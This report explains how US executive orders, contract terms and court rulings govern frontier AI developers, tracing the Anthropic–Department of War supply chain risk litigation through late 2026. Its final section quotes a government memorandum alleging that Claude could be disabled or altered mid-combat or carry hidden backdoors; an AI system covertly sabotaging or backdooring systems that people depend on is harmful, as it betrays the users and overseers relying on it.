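# Executive Orders and Court Rulings in the Governance of US Frontier AI Developers

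## Executive orders, federal agencies and the courts

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Congress has passed no general statute on what they may build or release. Since 2025, President Donald Trump's administration has instead governed them through executive orders, terms in government contracts, a formal finding that one company's products endanger military systems, and a letter that put the same company's newest models under export controls. Axios' *AI+ Government* (June 2026) described the result as a "shadow AI policy", with case-by-case interventions and few published standards.

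Developers, customers, states and watchdog groups have contested some of these acts in court. The biggest dispute is between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense. The department wanted the right to use Claude for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not lift its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Officials viewed this as a vendor claiming a veto over military operations. In February and March 2026 they cut the company off and declared it a supply chain risk, a statutory finding that someone could use a product to harm or disable government systems. Anthropic challenged these actions in two courts, and by the end of September it had won in one and lost in the other.

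Much of the argument in these cases concerns where an official's power comes from, and very little of that law is special to AI.

### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a signed, published instruction from the President to federal agencies. No law gives a general definition of the term, according to *Executive Orders*, a guide written for Congress (Richards, 2021). George Washington issued one of the first when he asked the heads of his departments for an account of their affairs.

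An executive order binds the people who work for the President. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), which makes "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Federal staff must follow this preference, but OpenAI and everyone else outside the government don't have to.

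An executive order can bind a company only if the President has legal authority to issue it. Richards gives two possible sources of that authority, the President's constitutional powers and powers that Congress has delegated by statute. The constitutional powers matter most in military and foreign affairs. Harry Truman, for instance, desegregated the armed forces in 1948 as their commander in chief. Orders about domestic business nearly always rely on a statute. When Trump moved to keep meat and poultry plants running in April 2020, he cited the Defense Production Act, which lets a President put contracts for national defense ahead of other work.

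A President can also ask developers to cooperate voluntarily, which doesn't require the legal backing that a command does. In Executive Order 14409 (June 2026), Trump invited developers to give the government early access to some new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described this as stopping short of formal licensing.

A President can issue an executive order fairly quickly. Under a procedure that John F. Kennedy laid down in 1962, the White House budget office circulates a draft to the agencies, Justice Department lawyers check its legality, and the Office of the Federal Register proofreads it before the President signs. Some Presidents have skipped these steps, which carries no legal penalty. Revoking an order can be just as quick. Trump rescinded Joe Biden's main order on AI, Executive Order 14110, on January 20, 2025,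 his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

### Justice Jackson's three categories

The leading case on presidential power is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman told his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills so that a strike would not stop production. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that Truman had in effect made a law, which only Congress can do. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected seizure as a way of settling strikes.

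Courts now rely more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential acts by how they relate to the will of Congress. The AI examples here are hypothetical.

1. The President acts with authorization from Congress, express or implied. His power is at its greatest, and judges start from a strong presumption that the act is lawful. *Example: Trump uses the Defense Production Act to move a military order for AI computing to the front of a supplier's queue.*
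2. Congress has neither granted the power nor denied it. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the President has only his own constitutional powers and the result depends heavily on circumstances. *Example: Trump orders every developer to report its largest training runs, with no statute for or against the demand.*
3. The President acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. His power is at its "lowest ebb", and he wins only if the Constitution puts the subject beyond the reach of Congress. *Example: Trump tells agencies to withhold money that Congress has already granted to states, to punish them for their AI laws.*

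Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category, because Congress had written its own procedures for seizing plants and Truman had not used them. The example about grants would probably fall into that category too. In his first term, Trump ordered agencies to withhold federal grants from "sanctuary" cities and counties, which limit their help to immigration authorities. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied Jackson's categories in *San Francisco v. Trump* and ruled against him.

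The middle category is the hardest to predict. Congress's silence can count as consent, but in the 1915 case Richards uses to illustrate this, the government could point to at least 252 earlier orders that Congress had left alone. AI has no comparable history. Even in the first category, a court must still decide how far the statute reaches. In February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). He took the supply chain route instead, so the judge did not have to decide whether the Act allows this.

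Jackson himself thought his grouping somewhat over-simplified. The Supreme Court agreed in 1981 that real cases fall along a spectrum.

### Rules, letters, contract terms and posts

Officials have several other instruments, and they differ in whom they reach and how much warning they give.

Agency rules take longer to make than executive orders. An agency with authority from Congress normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments and then issues a final rule that binds everyone it covers. Axios reported that in June 2026 the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, was considering a rule on data security for contractors whose language models process government information. Rules also bind the government itself. Under Department of War regulations, the under secretary for intelligence must assess the risk before the Secretary can exclude a supplier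 as a supply chain risk.

A letter goes to one company and can take effect the day it arrives. Anthropic has received two important ones. In the first, dated March 3, 2026, Hegseth barred it from supplying products for national security systems. The ban took effect immediately, and the company had thirty days to appeal. In the second, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls that led Anthropic to take down its Fable and Mythos models. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, dates that letter to June 12 and the models' return to July 1. Like an executive order, a letter must be based on a statute or a rule, but nobody outside the government gets a chance to comment on it beforehand.

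On January 9, 2026, Hegseth instructed his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. The clause binds only developers that sign, and those that refuse lose the sale. Judge Rita Lin, who is hearing Anthropic's case in California, has agreed throughout the case that the department may choose any AI vendor it likes.

Trump has also instructed agencies through social media. At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, 2026, he wrote on Truth Social, his own platform, that he was directing every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with six months for departments such as the Department of War to phase it out. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*, an earlier guide than the one by Richards, found that executive orders, presidential memoranda and proclamations differ more in form than in substance. A post can carry an instruction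 just as these documents do, and agencies treated this one as an instruction. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models that day, and State Department staff passed on instructions to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". No company had to obey the post, but it hurt Anthropic badly because federal agencies were its customers.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth went further, declaring on X that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. Because this was a command to private companies, it needed statutory authority, and Judge Lin found that the statute he relied on did not authorize a ban that broad. The government's lawyers described the formal letter that followed more narrowly, as excluding Anthropic from purchases for national security systems.

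### Why lawsuits go after the agency

The suit over Truman's order named the Commerce Secretary as the defendant, and most challenges since have also been brought against officials rather than the President. Part of the reason is the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute under which people sue federal agencies. It lets courts set aside, or annul, unlawful agency actions, but the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that it does not allow direct review of the President's actions. Judges have also been reluctant since the nineteenth century to issue orders to a sitting President. They do issue orders to the officials who carry out his instructions, and an executive order has no practical effect if a court bars everyone responsible from carrying it out.

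An executive order may have no effect on a company until an agency acts on it. The President may give a general instruction without reasons, but the agency's action has a date and a responsible official, and the agency must be able to produce the documents it relied on.

In its California case, Anthropic sued the Department of War, Hegseth and many other agencies. The government won on the claim that Trump's post exceeded the President's powers. But Judge Lin ruled that most of the agencies that had obeyed the post violated a provision of the Administrative Procedure Act that allows an agency to impose a sanction only as the law authorizes. She also found that the post was part of an unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. That finding rests on the First Amendment, which limits both Presidents and agencies.

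### From the agency's act to the appeal

To challenge an agency's action in court, a party files either a complaint or a petition for review. A complaint opens an ordinary lawsuit before a single judge in a federal district court. A petition for review goes directly to an appeals court, but only where a statute allows it. Anthropic filed both on March 9, 2026, because Hegseth had used two statutes. The complaint challenged the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a narrow law on military purchasing. The petition challenged the designation under the broader Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which gives review to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

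A final ruling can take months or years, so challengers often ask for protection in the meantime. In a district court that means a preliminary injunction, an order that halts the contested act while the lawsuit continues. The test comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2008. The plaintiff must show that:

- it is likely to win the case in the end;
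- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction;
- the balance of hardships tips in its favor;
- an injunction is in the public interest.

Harm is irreparable when money cannot later compensate for it. Lost revenue often qualifies in suits against federal agencies, because the government is largely immune from claims for damages. When the government is the defendant, courts usually treat the balance of hardships and the public interest as one factor. The Ninth Circuit applies a somewhat more lenient test. A plaintiff who raises serious legal questions can get an injunction without showing a likely win if the hardships tip sharply in its favor. *Winter* itself concerned national security. Environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's sonar training, which they said harmed whales, and the Supreme Court sided with the Navy, giving great weight to its officers' view of what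 training required.

In an appeals court, the equivalent request is for a stay, which suspends the agency's action during review. Judges weigh nearly the same four factors.

Anthropic got opposite answers to its two requests. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin (2026) granted a preliminary injunction that restored the position of February 27, before the posts, but left the Department of War free to drop Claude and move to other providers by lawful means. On April 8, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), three D.C. Circuit judges refused a stay. They weighed a contained financial risk to a single company against the prospect of judges managing how the military gets vital AI technology during an armed conflict. They wrote that the "equitable balance here cuts in favor of the government", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply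 chain risk’ designation*. (The newspaper mistakenly called the request one for a preliminary injunction, which has a similar test.) The judges did agree to speed up the case, and heard argument on May 19.

Suits against agencies seldom go to trial. The judge reads the administrative record, the file of material behind the agency's decision, and can grant summary judgment if the parties have no genuine dispute about the facts that matter. The standard favors the agency, because the challenger must show that its action was unlawful or "arbitrary and capricious", for instance because officials ignored an important part of the problem or gave a reason that the evidence contradicts.

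On August 27 Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The government had argued that it distrusted the company because of its contract demands, and would have judged the risk the same way if Anthropic had said nothing in public. She found that the record supported the opposite conclusion. She also called the record "slim"; the government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum. Her ruling permanently blocked the designation, MeriTalk reported.

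A month later, but on the FASCSA designation, the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under that statute or the Constitution, and that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the Secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes, although the judges also disagree about the Constitution. The government has the practical advantage for now because the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion from military contracts, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

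In the last stage, the loser in a district court can appeal to the federal circuit court for its region. The government appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit on April 2, and both sides then asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit. A party that loses before a three-judge appeals panel can ask the full court to reconsider (rehearing en banc) or ask the Supreme Court to take the case. Anthropic asked for rehearing on October 13. Courts grant few such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this one will probably succeed because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when he wrote on November 20.

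### Chronology, January 2025 to November 2026

Trump issued new AI directives both before and during the litigation. The official list in *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* includes a November 2025 order launching the Genesis Mission, a program of AI for science, and a December 2025 order against state AI laws. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Three days later, according to the Congressional Research Service, he issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, directing the security agencies to speed up their use of AI.

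| Date | Event | Form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 20, 2025 | Trump rescinds Biden's Executive Order 14110 | Executive order |
| January 23, 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14179, which calls for a new AI action plan | Executive order |
| July 23, 2025 | Trump signs orders on the AI models that agencies buy (14319) and on AI exports (14320) | Executive orders |
| November 24, 2025 | Trump launches the Genesis Mission | Executive order |
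| December 11, 2025 | Trump signs the order against state AI laws | Executive order |
| January 9, 2026 | Hegseth requires an "any lawful use" clause in military AI contracts | Contract term |
| February 27, 2026 | Trump and Hegseth announce the break with Anthropic | Social media posts |
| March 3, 2026 | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk | Determination and letter |
| March 9, 2026 | Anthropic sues in California and petitions the D.C. Circuit | Complaint and petition |
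| March 26, 2026 | Judge Lin halts the government's measures against Anthropic | Preliminary injunction |
| April 2, 2026 | The government appeals to the Ninth Circuit | Appeal |
| April 8, 2026 | The D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the FASCSA designation | Denial of a stay |
| June 2, 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Executive order |
| June 5, 2026 | Trump signs National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 | Memorandum |
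| June 12, 2026 | The Commerce Department puts export controls on Anthropic's newest models | Letter |
| July 1, 2026 | The models return | End of the withdrawal |
| August 27, 2026 | Judge Lin rules for Anthropic on most claims | Summary judgment |
| September 25, 2026 | The D.C. Circuit upholds the FASCSA designation, 2–1 | Appeals court judgment |
| September 29, 2026 | Trump makes "Super Intelligence" the official term for AI | Executive order |
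| October 13, 2026 | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case | Petition for rehearing |
| November 20, 2026 | The petition is still pending | No ruling yet |

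## Conditions the government sets as a buyer of AI

A procurement condition is a term that a company must accept to sell to the government. If an agency refuses to buy politically biased language models, a developer can still sell them to everyone else, whereas a ban by Congress would require every developer to comply or face a penalty.

Presidents have long used federal purchasing to pursue policies they could not easily get through Congress. In 1965 Lyndon Johnson ordered federal contractors to take affirmative action in hiring, and that order stood until Trump revoked it in January 2025.

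### Why a buyer has more freedom than a regulator

In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.* (1940), steel companies objected to minimum wages that the Labor Secretary had set for government suppliers. The Supreme Court threw out their suit, reasoning that the government, like a private business, may decide whom it deals with and on what terms.

Congress also gave the President considerable authority over purchasing in the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, which lets him set policies that serve economy and efficiency. An order that fits the Act falls into the first of Justice Jackson's categories, where presidential power is greatest.

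Courts disagree about how much power the Act gives the president. In 1979 the D.C. Circuit upheld Jimmy Carter's order denying large contracts to companies that broke his wage and price guidelines, because holding down contractors' prices would save the government money. In 1996 the same court struck down Bill Clinton's order against buying from companies that permanently replaced strikers. Labor law allowed employers to replace strikers permanently, and the judges saw the order as labor regulation in the form of a purchasing rule. When Joe Biden required contractors' employees to get vaccinated against COVID-19, three appeals courts found that the Act probably did not allow it. The Ninth Circuit sided with Biden but vacated its ruling after he dropped the mandate.

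A condition the President sets is therefore legally safer when it concerns the product the government is buying than when it concerns how the seller runs the rest of its business.

### The order on "woke AI"

Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on July 23, 2025. He wrote that the government should be slow to regulate how AI models work "in the private marketplace" but has an obligation not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. One of his examples was a model, apparently Google's Gemini in early 2024, that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures.

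Agencies may buy only large language models whose developers followed two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- Truth-seeking: the model answers factual questions truthfully, puts historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality: the model does not manipulate its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into its outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

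The neutrality principle is easier to meet than it looks because it makes an exception for ideological judgments that the user can see. Trump told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, to let vendors comply by disclosing their ideological judgments, for instance in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything.

OMB's director, Russell Vought, issued the guidance on December 11, 2025, three weeks after Trump's deadline. Under Vought (2025), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, an agency that wants to buy a language model must ask the vendor for at least four things:

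- the acceptable use policy, in which the developer sets out appropriate and inappropriate uses;
- a model, system or data card, which summarizes training, known risks and test scores;
- tutorials or guides for users;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

Large developers already publish most of this for their ordinary customers. If its planned use calls for it, an agency can ask for more, such as the results of the vendor's own bias tests, the content the vendor's safety filters block, and any changes the vendor made to satisfy a foreign government. Vought told agencies to avoid, where they can, demanding model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model.

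The penalties are contractual. Agencies must label the relevant terms as material to eligibility and payment, so they can terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under Trump's order, the vendor then also pays for removing its model.

Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They must put the terms in all new contracts for language models, but need to add them to existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticized the weaker requirement for existing contracts and the reliance on vendors to evaluate themselves. The second criticism is hard to rebut when agencies require only the minimum disclosure, because none of its four items is an independent test. The guidance will lapse in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

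### The "any lawful use" clause

Vought exempted national security systems, although he encouraged agencies to apply the principles there too. The Department of War set a different condition for its own purchases. In its AI strategy of January 9, 2026, Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026). He gave his acquisition office 180 days, until July 8, to add the "any lawful use" clause to the department's AI contracts. Defense One (2026) explained that the military's use of AI would then have to meet only the legal standard that the military applies to force in general.

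Civilian agencies must therefore collect a developer's acceptable use policy, while the military wants models on which such a policy places no limits.

The government's argument for the clause is that elected officials should decide how the military uses AI. Congress makes the laws on surveillance and the use of force, and commanders answer to an elected President for obeying them. If a vendor can add its own prohibitions, an unelected company gets a say in military operations and might use it while one is under way. Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose" in a post quoted by The Mary Sue.

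Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* reports that within hours of the break with Anthropic over its bans on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, Hegseth and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman announced an agreement in principle to replace Claude with OpenAI's models. Altman said he had received guarantees on the same two uses. Because Hegseth had just refused Anthropic such guarantees, observers suspected that OpenAI's were weaker.

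OpenAI's published terms allow the department to use the company's system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. OpenAI has three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. It relies partly on technical control to enforce them. The models run only in the cloud, where OpenAI operates its own safety systems and can update the classifiers, programs that check how people use the models. On March 2, after criticism of the vague wording, Altman announced additions to the contract. According to The Intercept (2026), he said the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service.

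The strength of the contractual limits depends on the law behind them. Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's contract refers to existing laws and to department policies that officials could later change. Mike Masnick, founder of the blog Techdirt, argued that intelligence agencies can already legally conduct some of the surveillance that OpenAI says it prohibits. In June, Trump gave the department 90 days to update one important policy, its directive on autonomous weapons.

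Google went further than OpenAI in April by extending Gemini to classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Its contract includes a qualified statement that the system shouldn't be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, according to Tom's Hardware. But Google agreed to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own, as Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, objected that Google had affirmed it could not veto uses of the system.

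The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) reported that Elon Musk's xAI also has an agreement for classified use. By early May, according to Fortune (2026), Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had also accepted similar terms, and only Anthropic had refused. This wide acceptance supports the government's view that its demand was commercially workable, but it is weaker evidence that the demand was wise, because the suppliers had by then seen what happened to Anthropic.

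On June 5, Trump extended the policy beyond the Department of War. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that personnel depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. If OpenAI's classifiers can block a request, its control over them may be hard to reconcile with this requirement. Agencies must also terminate contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum's policies. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year at a time.

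### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) tried to bring both conditions into civilian purchasing. It published a first draft of a standard AI clause on March 6, a week after the break with Anthropic. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required vendors to license their systems for "any lawful Government purpose" and follow the Unbiased AI Principles. It would also have barred systems from refusing requests because of the vendor's own policies, though vendors would not have had to retrain their models to comply.

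After heavy criticism from industry, GSA published a revised draft on June 17 that dropped the broad license and the ban on refusals. The government's license now covered only the purposes in the contract and the features the vendor sells commercially, as the lawyers Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) explained in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. But GSA also made the duty of neutrality stricter in that draft, then relaxed it in the final clause, which it issued at the end of September.

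| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When the clause applies | A contractor provides or uses AI in a GSA contract | A language model processes government data, with some exceptions | The government is buying AI; contractors' internal tools are mostly exempt |
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to ensure the Unbiased AI Principles | Contractor must ensure them | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity |
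| Suspension by the government | Until the vendor fixes performance issues | Until the vendor fixes performance issues | At any time |
| Vendor's liability for removal costs | Reasonable costs, no cap | Cap set by the contracting officer | At most 25% of the affected order |

GSA cut most references to the Unbiased AI Principles from the final clause (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, responded "Hallelujah" and said the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was, technically and contractually (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

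The principles remain because Trump's order is still in force and GSA cannot repeal it. On request, contractors must supply documentation and testing methods tied to the principles. The government may also run its own tests for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what that phrase meant and worried that officials could use it to reject vendors over content they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology also saw some room for political pressure, but much less than in the drafts.

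The clause took effect on October 19 as a class deviation, which lets GSA depart from its usual acquisition regulations for a whole group of contracts before it completes a formal rulemaking. It remains policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a rule, and GSA has said it will take public comments on such a rule. Contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, GSA planned to include it in a November 6 update of its Multiple Award Schedule, the standing contracts through which agencies buy commercial products. If the clause conflicts with a vendor's terms of service, the clause prevails.

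GSA has meanwhile resumed buying from Anthropic, so the company can evidently still be a good supplier for civilian work even though the military finds its limits unacceptable. On October 27, GSA expanded its purchasing agreement with Anthropic, giving agencies 40% off usage of Claude models with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

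### The unconstitutional conditions doctrine

Even a condition that a statute authorizes may violate the Constitution. Under the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, the government may not require people to give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit, even if it could refuse them the benefit for other reasons. For AI developers, the right at stake is usually free speech. The Supreme Court's reasoning rests on five premises.

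1. The government owes nobody a contract. This is the lesson of *Lukens Steel*, and it explains why most purchasing decisions raise no constitutional issue at all.
2. It still may not use a benefit to suppress a right. In *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), a Texas public college did not renew the contract of a teacher who had criticized its governing board. The Court held that his lack of any right to the job did not defeat his free speech claim, since otherwise officials could achieve indirectly what they may not command. In 1996 it extended similar protection to independent contractors in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr*.
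3. The condition must actually burden a right. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), law schools opposed a statute that withdrew federal money from universities unless they gave military recruiters the same access as other employers. The Court ruled for the government. Congress could have required this access directly, so it could also attach the requirement to funding.
4. The government may decide what its own money pays for. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Court upheld rules against abortion counseling in federally funded family planning projects. Doctors could still give such advice outside the project.
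5. It may not use the money to control speech outside the program. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving funds to fight HIV/AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution. They would have had to profess the government's view as their own, even when spending private money.

Most of the difficulty is in drawing the line between the last two premises. Chief Justice John Roberts admitted in the 2013 case that the line was "hardly clear", because the government can always define its program broadly enough to include the disputed condition. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, thought the government had chosen partners who shared its aims. By his reasoning, the government could prefer a developer that believes in its military mission. The majority's view gives a developer more protection,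 but only for speech.

The government can defend Executive Order 14319 by arguing that it is buying text for its own staff to use. An agency may choose an encyclopedia for its accuracy, and nobody thinks it censors the publishers it turns down. The Supreme Court has also tolerated vague standards in such choices. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), it let officials consider "general standards of decency" when awarding grants to artists, reasoning that imprecision matters less when the government acts as a patron than as a regulator. That reasoning weakens a constitutional challenge based on McSherry's complaint about "unsolicited ideological content".

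Developers would reply that Trump singled out one side of a political argument by naming DEI as a dogma. They could cite *Legal Services Corporation v. Velazquez* (2001), in which the Court struck down a speech restriction that barred lawyers in a federally funded program for the poor from challenging welfare laws. But those lawyers spoke for private clients against the government, while a federal employee using a chatbot is the government's own user. The government probably has the better argument as long as the condition applies only to the version it buys.

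### A refusal to buy and a demand that reaches everyone

Suppose the Department of War declines to buy Claude because Anthropic forbids two uses that the department wants. The fourth premise covers this refusal almost completely. A buyer that needs a truck to carry ten tons can turn down one that carries five. Anthropic can keep its limits for other customers and still criticize military AI in public. Its legal position would be stronger only if officials had rejected Claude because of that criticism, which is the retaliation claim.

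The department could offer to buy Claude only if Anthropic drops the two limits for all its customers. The terms for a bank or a hospital have no obvious effect on what the military can do with its own copy, so this condition would look like the one the Court rejected in 2013. The department might answer that its contractors also use Claude, which could justify asking for different terms on military projects but not for every customer.

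Anthropic could still lose on the third premise, because it would have to show that its usage limits are speech. The government would call them rules about what customers may do with a product. It would rely on *FAIR*, where the schools had to admit recruiters but remained free to condemn the military's policies. Anthropic would reply that it builds many of its limits into the model's answers, and that deciding what Claude will and won't write is similar to editing. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about which posts to show as expression, which helps Anthropic somewhat. But the majority did not address feeds that respond only to users' behavior, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted whether a company's choices remain expressive once it leaves them to an AI.

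If the speech argument failed, the company could argue that the rule exceeds what the 1949 Act allows. A rule about how a seller deals with private customers has little to do with economical purchasing, and it resembles Clinton's order on strikers more than Carter's order on prices.

Nobody in the government has openly demanded that a developer drop its limits for all customers, but some of the government's conditions could partly have that effect because developers commonly train one model and sell it to everyone. Google can loosen the filters on a military version of Gemini without changing the public version. But the final GSA clause requires contractors to make reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" their models for objectivity, and a developer that retrains its main model to comply also changes it for private users. The developer can avoid this by building a separate government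 version if government sales are large enough to pay for one.

NSPM-11's rule on terminating contracts raises a similar problem, because Trump did not limit the "pattern of conduct" to a company's work under the contract in question. Agencies that count only a vendor's interference with government systems are choosing reliable suppliers. If they also count how the vendor treats private customers, they come closer to imposing a condition like the one the Court struck down in 2013.

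## What counts as a supply chain risk

The Department of War can stop buying Claude whenever it likes. But its contractors choose their own suppliers, so the department needs a separate power to keep Claude out of the work they do for it. Congress has provided two such powers, in 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and FASCSA, which officials may use only against a "supply chain risk". Officials rarely used these powers before 2026. An early Lawfare analysis of the dispute found one publicly reported case, from September 2025.

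The classic danger is hidden tampering, such as a foreign intelligence service planting code in a router before the Army installs it. Anthropic, however, wrote its two limits into its contract terms and defended them in public, so the courts had to decide whether a supplier can be a supply chain risk for something it does openly.

### The two definitions

Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system to spy on or degrade it. These systems include those used for intelligence, military command and weapons. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California traced the section to a 2010 Senate report, which warned that the globalized technology industry left military networks open to attack. Defense Department instructions from 2012 described the threat as coming from foreign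 intelligence, terrorists "or other hostile elements".

FASCSA defines supply chain risk as the risk that "any person" might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" information technology to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how it works. The D.C. Circuit quoted this definition in its September 25 opinion, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse has posted.

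Congress wrote "any person" in the newer statute where the older one has "an adversary", and "manipulate" where the older one has "subvert". Subverting a system means working against it, but manipulating it can simply mean operating it, as a pilot manipulates the controls of a plane.

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | The Secretary of War, after consulting procurement officials | The head of the agency |
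| Required written findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute requires none in advance, though the Constitution may | Advance notice and a chance to respond, unless an urgent national security interest justifies a delay |
| What the exclusion reaches | Contracts and subcontracts for the department's national security systems | The agency's contracts for information technology, and subcontracts that use the supplier for the agency's work |
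| Which court reviews it | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit only, on a petition filed within 60 days |

Both statutes have another safeguard, which became important in California. The official who orders the exclusion must tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they were not reasonably available.

### From the ultimatum to the denial of reconsideration

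The department had trusted Anthropic for some time. Its counterintelligence agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after eighteen months of vetting, and in July 2025 the department and Anthropic signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms already prohibited the two disputed uses. That fall the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform, and officials asked Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions. Anthropic removed most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

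On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said he had other vendors who would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". He threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk or force it to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act if it refused. Amodei refused publicly on February 26, saying his company could not agree "in good conscience". He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor. Trump and Hegseth announced the break with Anthropic on social media the next day.

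Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote the formal justification on the following Monday, March 2. He had also been negotiating the contract with Amodei. His memorandum made several claims:

- AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation", and Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of combat if it thought someone had crossed its red lines.
- The department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party", with possible hidden biases or backdoors.
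- Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations, and its terms would give it an "operational veto".
- The company had become increasingly hostile in the press during private negotiations, and one of its leaders had questioned the use of Claude in an active military operation.

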